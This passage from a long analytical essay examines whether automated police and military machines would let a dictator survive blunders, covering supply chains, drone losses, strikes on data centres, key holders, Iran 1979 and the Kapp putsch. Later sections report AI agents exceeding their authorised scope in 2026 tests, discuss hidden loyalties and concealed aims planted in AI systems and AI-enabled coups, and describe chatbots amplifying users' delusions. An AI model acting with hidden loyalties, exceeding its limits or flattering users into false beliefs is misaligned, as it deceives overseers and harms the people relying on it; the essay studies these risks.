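| Batteries | China makes over three-quarters of lithium-ion batteries | Lead-acid batteries or petrol engines |
| Motors | Many countries, but mostly with Chinese magnets | Heavier motors with weaker magnets |
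| Cameras and other sensors | A few large firms, mainly in East Asia | Parts from phones and cars |
| Ammunition and explosives | Dozens of countries | Simpler explosives from local chemical plants |
| Electricity | The national grid | Diesel generators and solar panels |
| Communications | National networks and foreign satellites | Short-range radio relays and fibre-optic cable |
| Central computing | Data centres full of imported chips | Small models on the machines themselves |
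| Repair labour | The regime's own technicians | Stripping broken machines for parts |

Advanced processors are the hardest of these to make but among the easiest to store. At 200 grams each, 100,000 processor boards would weigh 20 tonnes, about one lorry load. Most should still work after ten years in a dry warehouse.

Constant heavy use is harder on chips. In 2024 Meta reported on training its Llama 3 model with 16,384 Nvidia chips. Faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days, a rate of about 9 faults per 100 chips per year. This is only a rough guide, because many faulty chips probably worked again after a reset and data centres have since moved to newer chips.

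Batteries wear out sooner than most other parts. A typical light lithium-ion pack loses about a fifth of its capacity after 500 to 1,000 full charges, so a robot that recharges twice a day would need a new pack after 8 to 16 months. Heavier types can last 3,000 charges, or about four years. A good brushless motor may run for 10,000 hours, which is 14 months of continuous use or nearly seven years at four hours a day.

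Charging the machines in an automated police force would take little electricity. If each machine averages 400 watts, 20,000 of them need 8 megawatts, which diesel generators could supply with about two road tankers of fuel a day.

Communications are more exposed to foreign decisions. The Institute for the Study of War found that many of the Russian drones attacking Ukrainian vehicles and railways in early 2026 used the satellite service Starlink and mesh networks, in which each drone relays signals for the others. An American company owns Starlink and can cut off a customer. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Ukraine has tried to reduce a similar dependence on private suppliers by developing its own battle-management software, Delta.

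### How quickly a war uses machines up

Ukraine's army has gone through drones quickly, and estimates of how many soon go out of date. In the war's second year, the Royal United Services Institute estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 a month, as Forces News reported in *Ukraine losing 10,000 UAV drones a month as it battles Russia*. By 2025, Ukrainian forces were using more than 200,000 a month on average, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. The Centre's figure of 10,000 a month for 2024 seems too low, since OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, gives about 2.2 million drones for that year.

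Ukraine kept fighting at this rate because production grew even faster. In 2025 it made 4.5 million FPV drones, which a pilot steers through a video link. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that in July 2026 President Zelensky put total drone production at 10 million a year and set a target of 20 million. Even in 2025, however, OSW estimated that a brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month but needed about 2,500.

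Russia's losses are also high. Ukraine claims to have shot down 24,000 Russian copter drones in August 2026 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine downed a record 24,000 Russian copter drones in August*).

Many of these drones explode on their targets, so they are closer to ammunition than to soldiers. A patrol robot should last much longer unless the ruler sends it to the front. A stock of 100,000 machines would last about two weeks at the rate Ukraine used drones in 2025, or about four months at the rate Ukraine says it shot down Russian copters in August.

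### A shrinking fleet

As an illustration, suppose a ruler has 100,000 patrol machines in a country of 20 million people, 4 million of whom live in the capital. At 20 security men per 1,000 inhabitants, the ratio in Northern Ireland, he would need 400,000 men for the whole country. Filling one post day and night takes about four men, so if a single machine can fill it, he needs 100,000 machines for the country, 20,000 of them for the capital.

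If 20 percent of the machines fail each year and he replaces none, the number left after t years is

100,000 × 0.8ᵗ.

About 51,000 remain after three years and 33,000 after five. He can still hold the capital for a little over seven years.

If he can obtain r new machines a year, the number left is

5r + (100,000 − 5r) × 0.8ᵗ.

The fleet therefore settles at five times the yearly supply, since at that size a fifth of it equals the number of new machines.

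| New machines a year | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Long-run size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51,000 | 33,000 | 11,000 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 61,000 | 46,000 | 29,000 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 76,000 | 66,000 | 55,000 | 50,000 |

Suppose a ruler needs 20,000 new machines a year to keep his whole automated force at full strength, but only 4,000 a year to hold the capital indefinitely. An embargo that stopped 80 percent of his supply would still leave him 4,000 a year, so he would lose most of the country but keep the capital.

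The real decline could be slower or more sudden. If technicians could rebuild half the failed machines with parts from the other half, the fleet would shrink by only 10 percent a year, leaving 59,000 machines after five years. But machines bought at the same time may also wear out at about the same time, so a fleet with batteries from one delivery might lose few machines for three years and many in the fourth.

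The capital also can't feed or power itself, so a ruler who retreats to it still has to hold a port, a power station and the roads between them. That probably makes 20,000 machines too few. One machine per post may also be optimistic, given how badly robots still perform at ordinary tasks. But many countries manage in quiet times with about 3 police officers per 1,000 people. At that ratio, 3,000 machines would be enough for a frightened capital where nobody was rebelling.

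### The weeks after the defeat

The number of machines near the capital when the war ends matters more than how much they wear out over several years. Saddam already had Republican Guard brigades in Baghdad when the 1991 revolt began. The revolt reached Karbala in six days, and no factory could have replaced a lost army in that time.

Suppose the ruler in the example loses 70,000 of his 100,000 machines in the war. He needs 20,000 to hold the capital, and the remaining 30,000 would stay above that number for nearly two years without replacements. If he loses 85,000, he is immediately 5,000 short. Adding 10,000 new machines a year would make up the shortage within twelve months, but the revolt might be over by then.

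A beaten army of machines may still be large enough to police a city, because unarmed people destroy far fewer machines than an enemy army does. The main danger to the ruler is that he will risk his reserve in one last offensive. Human forces might refuse, as German sailors did in 1918, but machines would keep attacking until too few were left to guard him.

### Data centres and power stations as targets

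A force that relies on central computing also depends on a few large buildings that cannot move. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated in November, lists a site at New Carlisle, shared by Amazon and Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts. That puts it ahead of Colossus 2, which was the largest on the list in September at about 946 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI, a research group, finds and measures such sites using satellite images, building permits and news reports, and an enemy could do the same.

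A dictator's data centres would probably be much smaller. The Russian internet company Yandex's largest data centre, at Kaluga, has a design capacity of 63 megawatts, according to the maker of the Ukrainian drones that hit it, quoted in Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026).

Three countries attacked data centres in 2026. On 1 March Iranian drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon divides each region into zones so that the region can keep running if one fails, but the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Water used to fight the fires caused further damage. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reports that more than six months later both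 locations were still mostly offline, with only five services restored at each.

Russia began striking Ukrainian data centres in September and has hit at least eight companies since the 23rd, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. A ballistic missile destroyed one centre on 19 October (NV, *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center*, 2026). The Russian technology site CNews reports that, according to Russia's defence ministry, another centre, hit in Dnipro on 2 December, helped the Ukrainian army process intelligence and satellite pictures, but nobody has independently confirmed this.

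Ukraine struck three Yandex data centres between 8 and 11 October. Two shut down completely, and replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). The centres held all three of Yandex's supercomputers. Specialists quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026) had not inspected the machines, but they expected soot to have ruined much of the electronics because the cooling system draws in outside air. They thought replacing the Nvidia chips could take years. Yandex, which has an interest in playing down the damage, later said the supercomputers were undamaged and that it had moved them to new sites (Meduza, *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site*, 2026).

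Spare capacity elsewhere made most of these losses bearable. Stokel-Walker reports in Scientific American that when Russia destroyed one of the hosting company MiroHost's data centres in Kyiv, only about one client in twenty suffered, because the company had reserved computers in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. A ruler who has just lost a war may have no neighbour willing to host his police computers, and he might not trust one that offered.

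Air defences stop most drones, but an attacker can afford to lose many because they cost far less than a data centre. Only about 10 percent of Ukraine's strike drones reach their targets, according to a RUSI study described in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. At that rate, five hits would take about fifty drones, which would cost $2.5 million if each costs $50,000. The Wall Street Journal puts the cost of AI data centres at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, so even a 100-megawatt site would cost at least $5 billion. Operators can put screens around generators and cooling units or build underground, but building underground would cost much more.

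An attacker can also cut off a data centre's power without striking the building. Damage to the power supply or cooling can disable the centre even if its servers are intact, according to Mint's *Decoded*. Ukraine hit Russian energy targets 194 times in the first half of 2026, eleven times as often as a year earlier, according to the law firm Steptoe. Russia has also attacked Ukraine's grid. CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion* notes that such strikes also weaken a country's ability to repair damage and keep industry running, which would slow the production of new machines.

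### Small models on the machines themselves

Neither army stopped fighting when it lost data centres, partly because most of its weapons don't need one. The Atlantic Council (2026) warns that when links to remote data centres degrade, forces that rely on them lose the service altogether. A model small enough to run on the machine itself avoids this problem, and drones that continue an attack after losing radio contact use such models.

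Such a model can already steer a vehicle and recognise people or weapons, and it could probably search for faces too. A face-recognition program can store a face as about one kilobyte of numbers, so the faces of everyone in a city of four million would take up about 4 gigabytes, less than the storage on a cheap phone. Combining everyone's calls, payments and movements would still require central computers, though an ordinary server room might be enough.

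Training new models requires the largest data centres. A ruler who lost those data centres would keep the models he had copied to his machines but might be unable to improve them. That would hurt him badly against an army that changes its methods every few weeks, but he could probably control an unarmed, unorganized population for years with old software.

Running models on the machines means each one needs a better processor and uses more of its battery on computing. It also makes the machines harder to recall, because a robot that can patrol without a signal may carry on with its last orders after the ruler has changed his mind.

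### Factories that run without people

This dependence would end only if machines could mine the materials, make every part, assemble and repair each other, and maintain the factories. The Japanese company Fanuc has for years run factories where robots build other robots, reportedly for up to a month without supervision. But people design those factories, bring in parts from other companies and fix what the robots cannot.

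Repair is harder to automate than assembly, because a factory robot repeats a known task while a damaged machine may have many different faults. Ukraine has a strong reason to automate repairs near the front, yet its soldiers are still asking for human technicians. If each machine needs two hours of a technician's time a week, 100,000 machines require about 5,000 technicians working 40-hour weeks, and 20,000 machines require about 1,000.

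Chips will probably be the last component that a regime learns to make without outside help. The most advanced chip-making machines contain more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. A regime that accepts older chips has an easier task, and one that has stockpiled enough chips can put off making its own for a decade.

No country has come close to a closed chain of this kind, and any date for one is a guess. TSMC, the world's most experienced chipmaker, took more than three years to build its first Arizona plant and bring it into full production, with human workers and suppliers from several countries. Even if robots could do all the work tomorrow, a ruler starting from nothing would be unlikely to finish the mines, chip plants and battery factories before the early 2030s. China could do it sooner because it already makes most of the inputs, but most dictators would need far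 longer or might never manage it. AI could greatly speed up the design work, but it would do less to speed up pouring concrete and installing equipment.

A regime that needed no foreign parts would still need its own factories, which are fixed targets. If a lost war destroyed its only chip plant or battery works, its stock of machines would shrink, and there might be no foreign supplier that had ever made parts to fit them.

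## The people who run the automated systems, and whether the systems obey

Until machines can repair and rebuild each other, a regime that relies on them also relies on people who could stop it from using force. These people differ in how much force they could stop and how quickly. The table includes holders of access keys, people whose code, device or signature is needed before the machines accept an order.

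| Group | What they could do | How soon it would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Key holders | Refuse to authorise an operation, or authorise one of their own | At once |
| Operators | Refuse to carry out an order | At once, until someone replaces them |
| Crews who charge and arm the machines | Stop work | Within days |
| Repair crews | Stop work, or do it badly | Over months |
| Developers | Withhold updates, or build in obedience to someone else | Over months, or at once if they prepared it earlier |
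| Suppliers | Withhold parts or online services | At once for services, up to years for parts |

Suppose a tenth of the working machines break down each month. If the repair crews go on strike, 90 percent of the force still works after one month and about half after six. Repair crews could therefore ruin a ruler in a long crisis but would barely affect a three-day revolt. Key holders could decide the outcome of such a revolt in an hour.

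### How a small group could control the machines

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research group Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) ask how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a state, including a stable democracy. They assume AI that outperforms the best human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. No such systems existed when they wrote, but they thought some could plausibly exist within five or ten years.

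The most obvious worry is that machines will openly obey one leader. A president can argue that the army's machines should follow his orders because he is commander-in-chief. Designers may train the machines to follow both the president and the law without settling which comes first when the two conflict, and in a war scare nobody may want to delay delivery to settle it. A dictator would want the machines deliberately designed to put him first.

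Machines could also have a hidden loyalty to someone other than their owner, such as the head of the company that developed them. Researchers have already trained models that conceal their aims until they can act on them, but only as demonstrations. In 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to build a hidden loyalty into a prominent system without anybody noticing. They expected it to become easier once AI systems do most of the work of building new ones, because a compromised system could pass its loyalty on to its successors. Inspectors may need AI as good as the developer's to find a hidden loyalty, so a dictator who buys his machines abroad would probably struggle to detect one.

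A few people might also have sole access to the most capable AI and use it to break into the army's machines or secretly build a force of their own. They would not need to control the whole army, because a small group can succeed if other forces stay out of the way. Davidson and colleagues point out that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and that 10 soldiers carried out Ghana's coup of 1981.

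If machines openly loyal to a ruler already in power replaced his soldiers, he would no longer face troops who refuse orders, but the machines' designers could threaten him through hidden loyalties or exclusive access. The remedies that Davidson and colleagues propose would only partly help him. He could buy from several suppliers, as they advise governments to do. But he would probably reject their rule that no single person should direct enough machines to stage a coup, because he would want that power himself.

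Their argument rests on scenarios and comparisons with older coups, because nobody has attempted a coup of this kind. But technicians and officials have refused to serve governments before, and two of those refusals show how much power such people can have.

### Tehran, February 1979

By February 1979 the Shah had left Iran, but his last prime minister, Shapour Bakhtiar, still had the remains of a large army. *nojeh plot* (2011) cites an estimate that 60 percent of military personnel deserted during the uprising.

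The air force depended on technicians called homafars, warrant officers who ranked below the commissioned officers. The Shah had bought some $12 billion of American arms in a decade, faster than Iran could train people to use them. New equipment sat idle in the ports, and the air force could not run its F-14 fighters without foreign help. *Where Was the Shah's Army?* (Smith, 1980) describes the homafars as educated men, most of whom had volunteered because civilian jobs were scarce. Smith was an American major who worked with the Iranian army until that February.

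The homafars showed their sympathies openly. On 1 February, the day the revolution's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, returned from exile, some air force personnel declared their support for him at a military parade. Over the next few days technicians joined demonstrations, and some refused to arm or service aircraft that the government might use against the crowds.

On the evening of 9 February, homafars at the Doshan Tappeh air base in Tehran watched a recording of Khomeini's return and began to demonstrate. Army patrols could not contain them, so the commanders sent in part of the Imperial Guard, the Shah's elite unit. The homafars took weapons from the base's stores and fought back. Civilians joined in from outside, trapping the guards between the two groups. The rebels shot down attack helicopters that came to help the guards. After two days the guards withdrew with heavy casualties.

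Smith was shut up in his house from 10 February, so he did not see most of the fighting. He dates the army's stand-down to 12 February. *The Iranian Military Under the Islamic Republic* (Schahgaldian, 1987), a RAND study based mainly on interviews with former members of Iran's armed forces, dates it to 11 February. According to the study, the split at the air base encouraged revolutionaries to attack barracks and police stations elsewhere. Tehran newspapers from 12 February, translated on the website Fire Next Time, describe city guards coming out of their barracks with a white flag. Some handed out weapons to young people who could show military discharge cards.

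The regime was already weak when the homafars fought. Conscripts were deserting, the ruler had gone, and a crowd was waiting outside the base. But the homafars beat the one unit that was still fighting, and the generals gave up. Smith guesses that the generals had planned a coup and that the battle ruined it.

The Shah's precautions against coups also helped the homafars. He had made the heads of the services report to him separately and let them communicate with one another only through him or his staff. This made it hard for them to plot and, after he left, to organise a defence.

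The homafars' skills did not give them power under the new regime. Clerics controlled the revolutionary courts, the neighbourhood committees and the Revolutionary Guard. They also purged the armed forces, evidently preferring a weaker air force to one they could not trust. Schahgaldian finds that the air force and other technical branches suffered large losses in the purges, although the regime had little ability to train replacements. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, notes that the air force at first failed to set up training for a new generation of technicians.

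### Berlin, March 1920

The Kapp putsch shows what unarmed officials can do. On 13 March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing politician, and General Walther von Lüttwitz took Berlin with a naval brigade. Most army commanders refused to defend the elected government, which fled the city.

Kapp now occupied the chancellery, but many senior civil servants would not take his orders. The central bank refused to pay him without an authorized signature. Trade unions and the governing Social Democrats called a general strike, which stopped the trains and much of the city's power and water. Kapp resigned on 17 March and later fled to Sweden.

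The strike probably did more damage than the civil servants, who could refuse Kapp and keep obeying a lawful government elsewhere in Germany. Officials under an established dictator seldom have that option. Still, the bank officials were in much the same position as a modern key holder, because Kapp's troops could have broken into the vault but could not produce a valid signature. If a machine had controlled the payments and accepted Kapp as chancellor, he would have got his money.

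### What gives technicians power, and what removes it

The homafars' strength came partly from their scarce skills, but grounding the fighters would not have stopped the Imperial Guard from retaking the base. The homafars also had physical access to weapons, and they could coordinate because they lived and worked together. The technicians of a machine army might have more power with less effort if they could switch the machines off. Otherwise they would be in a worse position than the homafars, because they would have to fight machines that were still running.

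A ruler can reduce this power by dividing access, so that one crew services motors, another handles software, and neither can stop a patrol. But the crews, like the Shah's commanders, might then be unable to work together when something goes wrong.

A small staff is easier to monitor. Software could watch all 5,000 technicians in the earlier example of a force of 100,000 machines, both at work and at home, but it would still miss a refusal that nobody had planned.

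AI could eventually do the maintenance as well, replacing the many repair workers, who can only do harm slowly. The regime would then depend more on the few people who update the maintenance system, and they can do harm quickly.

### Why a blunder changes their position

A well-paid technician who holds the keys to the automated systems has little reason to risk his life by disobeying a ruler who looks secure. After losing a war, the ruler may blame the technicians, because a failure of the machines is a more comfortable explanation than his own decision to fight. The technicians would also start to worry about how the next government would treat them. Iran's revolutionaries shot up to 31 generals between February and May 1979. They spared General Abbas Gharabaghi, who had ordered the troops back to barracks. Smith suspects that Gharabaghi had made a deal with the clergy but cites no direct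 evidence.

An enemy would also have good reason to try to win over a key holder, because one key holder could be more useful than a regiment. The enemy could easily promise him money, a passport and immunity from prosecution. He might not believe the promise, however, especially if he had authorised a massacre and, like many of Saddam's security men, feared the next government.

How much the key holders' doubts matter depends on how many of them must agree. Suppose there are five key holders, and the machines accept an order only if a set number of them approve it. Before a defeat, each has a 10 percent chance of refusing an order to fire on the capital and a 1 percent chance of being willing to turn the machines on the ruler. The defeat raises these chances to 40 and 10 percent. If the five decide independently, the results are as follows.

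| Keys needed | Refusals block the force, before defeat (%) | After defeat (%) | Enough holders would seize the force, before defeat (%) | After defeat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | Under 0.01 | 1 | 5 | 41 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9 | 32 | Under 0.01 | 0.9 |
| 5 of 5 | 41 | 92 | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 |

Requiring three keys looks best for the ruler in quiet times, when he has less than a 1 percent chance of either problem. After the defeat, there is almost a one in three chance that he cannot use his force. Real key holders would also influence each other, making it more likely that three refuse together. The ruler could instead keep a master key that works alone, which would let him act without anyone's approval, but would let anyone who stole it do the same.

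### Seizing power or ending the regime

A technician who turns the machines against the ruler can take power himself, but if he only switches them off, power goes to whoever is ready to take it. The homafars did not try to govern. There were many of them, they shared the crowd's loyalties, and a movement with its own leader was ready to take over.

The Mamluks of Egypt are an example of the other outcome. They were soldiers whom the sultans bought as slaves, partly because men without local families seemed unlikely to join local plots. In 1250 they killed the sultan, and Mamluks ruled Egypt until 1517. Five people with the keys to 100,000 machines would be more like the Mamluks than like the homafars, because they would already control the force and would need nobody else's help to keep it. If they had used the machines against the population, they would also have a strong reason not to switch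 them off.

A takeover by key holders, like a conquest, could end the old regime but leave the population facing the same machines. The new ruling group might also shrink. Davidson and colleagues note that a coup leader could later replace even his closest allies with AI systems. Technicians are therefore most likely to free a country when a successor they trust is close at hand and they expect to be safe under him.

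### Would the machines obey?

So far this assumes that machines obey whoever has authority over them, but in 2026 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) from more than one developer failed to do so. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August in its *Brief independent investigation* that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. Anthropic admitted to similar behaviour by its models, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

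None of these systems was armed, and none had changed sides the way a soldier does. METR thought the agents in the July attack were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. But large numbers of them worked together to exceed their limits, so the ten-unit example, in which the machine stays at its post, may be too simple. A patrol force that behaved like this might fire on the wrong people or attack across a border, creating a new crisis for the ruler.

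Some would say that a machine's obedience should not count as loyalty. A guard stays with a ruler because of his pay, his guilt or his fear of the rebels, and the ruler can influence all of these. Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that sanctions neither motivate nor deter autonomous AI, and that authoritarian states are as exposed to this as democracies. This is legal theory rather than evidence. Deterrence also matters less for machines, because engineers can retrain a faulty system or switch it off, provided they notice the fault in time. Davidson and colleagues suggest that someone might seize power with AI systems that only pretend to share his aims, and later lose power to them.

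One reply is that the machines only need to be more reliable than a ruler's soldiers. A force that ignored one order in a hundred would have served Nicholas II far better than the soldiers who mutinied in Petrograd in 1917. The machines may also become more reliable, because developers have strong commercial reasons to fix agents that exceed their authority.

This reply is persuasive for small, scattered errors but weaker for a crisis, because good behaviour on ordinary patrols is little evidence of how the machines will act when people in the capital revolt and orders conflict. OpenAI could postpone a release when its tests went badly, but a ruler who has just lost his army might have to use whatever machines he had.

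### Losing the whole force at once

Identical machines can all fail at the same moment, which soldiers rarely do. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, by Microsoft's estimate, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. If a machine army failed in the same way, the regime would depend on its repair crews within hours.

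A ruler can reduce the risk of losing his whole automated force at once by using several designs. Suppose each design has a 1 percent chance per year of a fault that disables every copy. If he uses one design, he has a 1 percent chance of losing everything. If he divides the force equally among four independent designs, that chance falls to one in 100 million, though he has about a 4 percent chance of losing at least a quarter of the force. Real designs often share chips and software, so the protection would be smaller. He would also have to watch four teams of developers, any of which might secretly build its system to obey someone else.

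An enemy could cause such a failure deliberately. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack that Western governments blamed on Russia disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems on a network that Ukraine's army used. Suppliers can be a weak point too. In September 2024 Israel detonated explosives it had secretly planted in thousands of pagers that Hezbollah had bought for its members.

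Taking control of a force is harder than disabling it, because the attacker has to make the machines accept his orders and reject the ruler's. Davidson and colleagues think a takeover could become feasible if one group had much better AI for hacking than everyone else. Machines designed in a hurry with the same AI might also share weaknesses, so finding a few of them could open most of the force to attack.

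A failure of this kind would not by itself end a regime. On a quiet night, technicians might restart the machines before most people noticed. After a defeat, a few hours could be enough for a crowd to take the palace or for plotters to arrest the ruler. An enemy who caused the failure could choose the moment. A cautious ruler might keep a few thousand armed men in reserve for such failures, but he would then depend again on soldiers who could refuse orders.

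## Could a fully automated regime absorb any mistake

A ruler who keeps armed men in reserve in case his machines fail still depends on people. A fully automated regime would not, and writers on AI disagree about whether it could survive even a catastrophic mistake. Some think it could last for centuries or longer, because it would not need help from anyone who could turn against it. Others think it would be brittle, because rulers often learn of their mistakes from the people they depend on.

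### Why it might last

The economist Bryan Caplan asked on Econlib (2005) whether the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were bound to be short-lived or were just unlucky. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union and China became much milder after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan concluded that "succession is the key to longevity". A totalitarian state that competes with freer ones has to let its future leaders see the outside world or fall behind, and what they see may demoralize them. He therefore thought the great dangers were world government and any technology that made succession easier.

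Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe such a technology in *AGI and Lock-in*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. They call a feature of society locked in once a moment has passed that greatly narrows how it could turn out in the long run. The philosopher William MacAskill summarises their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A ruler who wanted to preserve a constitution indefinitely could:

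- train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal;
- make every police and military machine obey the constitution, and have them stop anyone from building machines that don't;
- store copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single attack could destroy them all;
- reload the original copy to check that later versions, which learn and change, still have the same goals.

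MacAskill adds other ways to keep a regime's leaders from changing their minds. Stalin, for example, might have trained close imitations of himself and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with them. A ruler who could design future citizens to approve of him would need almost no police. MacAskill also expects AI to predict events so well that leaders would be much less likely to lose power by mistake.

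His main concern is whether a ruler's values last, not whether a particular government does. He also thinks a single country could lock in its system indefinitely only if it came to dominate the world or could permanently hold its own against other powers. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* treats this requirement as a serious obstacle. By its account, a regime would have to control a large part of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change.

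### Why it might be brittle

The method that preserves a constitution would also preserve any mistake in it. The Chinese Communist Party began to retreat from the Great Leap Forward in 1960 because its leaders could still change the rules. If Mao had written communal farming into a constitution that machines enforced, the party could not have given peasants back their private plots. Mao could have kept a right to amend it, but then anyone who gained control of that right could have used it against him.

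The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality makes values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, he notes that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely yet often change their values, and that old software rots. The comparison with firms and nations is fairly weak, since their members leave or die and nobody can restore the founders from a copy. Software is a better comparison, because a program that never changes stops working properly when the equipment around it changes. The regime would therefore have to keep updating its machines, and each update could introduce an error.

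A regime that needs nobody's cooperation may also miss warnings. In November 2022, Chinese crowds held up blank sheets of paper to protest against the government's zero-covid restrictions. On 7 December the government announced its biggest relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began. Public anger and the economic and administrative strain mentioned in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) helped push the government to drop the policy, and the regime survived. A fully automated regime could have kept such a policy for years.

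Kulveit and colleagues argue that past systems depended on human work, so they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, and that AI could remove this limit. A ruler might then stop receiving warnings from his population at the same time as he stopped needing them. The population may not have restrained him much in the first place. *Mises’ democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, Caplan's (2007) critique of the economist Ludwig von Mises, argues that the threat of revolution restrains dictators much less than Mises believed.

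The brittle view is therefore most convincing about dangers that automation would not remove, such as foreign enemies and machine faults. A ruler who misjudged those could still fall, so it matters whether AI would give him better information.

### What AI advisers would know

Autocrats want to stop opponents from organising, but they also want to know who is angry. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, explains that these aims conflict because people who fear punishment hide what they think. Some regimes therefore run opinion polls whose results only officials may see.

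The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that machine learning could turn the concentration of information, long a weakness of dictatorships, into an advantage. Farrell, Newman and Wallace disagreed in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), arguing that officials whose careers depend on good figures will keep falsifying them, and that a system that learns from false figures will repeat the falsehoods.

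The political scientist Eddie Yang tested a related claim by applying a censorship model from an unnamed Chinese social media company to 10 million posts on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. The model was less accurate where there had been more censorship. According to Yang's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), accuracy dropped further in crises, when people said what they really thought. Adding even large amounts of censored data barely helped, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China's government did not censor, improved the model significantly.

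Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem". It suggests that a totalitarian world government would face a trade-off that Caplan did not discuss. There would be no free countries to demoralize the government's future leaders, but also none to supply it with uncensored data.

The experiment is weaker evidence about rulers' decisions than about censorship. Many large language models learn from the open internet, so a ruler who buys or copies one gets much of the outside data that Yang had to add. A commenter on Farrell's post points out that the Chinese regime has lasted since 1949 by relying on informants and local officials, and may not need especially good data.

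Rulers can get much of the information they need without relying on frightened people. An AI adviser with satellite measurements of the harvest could have told Mao that the grain his officials reported did not exist. Before Galtieri seized the Falklands, an AI adviser could have studied British newspapers and parliamentary debates, though it might still have guessed wrong about Britain's response. AI should therefore reduce mistakes about harvests and foreign armies more than mistakes about what a key holder privately thinks.

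Finding hidden opponents is harder still, because there are so few of them. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a system that is 99 percent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It catches nearly all ten but also flags about 10,000 innocent people. Better AI cannot eliminate these false alarms, as they argue, but it can greatly reduce them. At 99.99 percent accuracy, the system would flag only about 100 innocent people. They object more convincingly that people learn to avoid whatever signals the system looks for and that officials manipulate the data.

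False alarms would also do little harm to a ruler with fully automated coercion, because his machines could wrongly detain 10,000 people without upsetting anyone he needed. Sania and colleagues similarly conclude that a system does not have to be accurate or advanced to support authoritarian control. In a partly automated regime, mistakes about essential staff would do more harm. Screening 5,000 loyal technicians at 99 percent accuracy would wrongly flag about 50 of them, and their colleagues might wonder who would be next.

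### Would the ruler hear the truth?

Good information doesn't help a ruler if nobody will pass it on. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a University of Chicago working paper, models how rational dictators end up badly informed. Repression makes a ruler safer now but makes losing power later worse for him. He then chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence, which makes another wrong decision more likely.

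AI could break this cycle, since a machine might be both loyal and competent. An AI adviser has no family for the ruler to threaten, but its developers do, and they may be afraid to deliver a system that keeps telling him he is wrong. If he fears that a capable system is secretly loyal to someone else, he may again choose loyalty over competence by picking a simpler system that he can inspect.

Chatbots can also mislead users without anyone intending it. CyberPeace (2026), discussing research from MIT and the University of Washington, describes "delusional spiraling", in which a person shares a half-formed belief, the chatbot agrees and amplifies it, and the person returns more confident. One man with no history of mental illness came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in an artificial reality. A ruler who hopes that an enemy will not fight could become convinced of it in the same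 way and start a war.

A ruler could guard against his own mistakes by consulting several independent AI systems and ordering one of them to argue against him. That would be easier and less risky than tolerating human critics. But he would have to want the criticism, and a ruler who has spent twenty years removing people who disagreed with him may well change the settings so that the systems agree with him. AI advisers therefore seem likely to help a cautious ruler more than a reckless one, even though the reckless one needs them more.

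### Three blunders

| Blunder | Partly automated regime | Fully automated regime | Deciding assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost war abroad, homeland untouched | Leader may fall, regime probably survives | Both survive | Only the ruler can command the machines |
| Famine or economic collapse | Probably survives famine, but strikes and lost imports may bring it down | Survives famine, but perhaps not a collapse of its own industry | The mistake spares whatever supplies the machines |
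| Lost war followed by invasion | Falls to a stronger invader | Falls to a stronger invader, at a higher cost | A stronger enemy is willing to pay that cost |

Suppose a ruler loses a war overseas, as Galtieri did in the Falklands. In a partly automated regime, few defeated soldiers come home who could mutiny. But ministers, generals and key holders know he has failed, and if a few of them can command the machines, they can replace him and keep the system. In a fully automated regime whose machines obey only him, his officials have nothing to threaten him with, and his factories can replace the losses. A committee that commanded the machines could still dismiss him.

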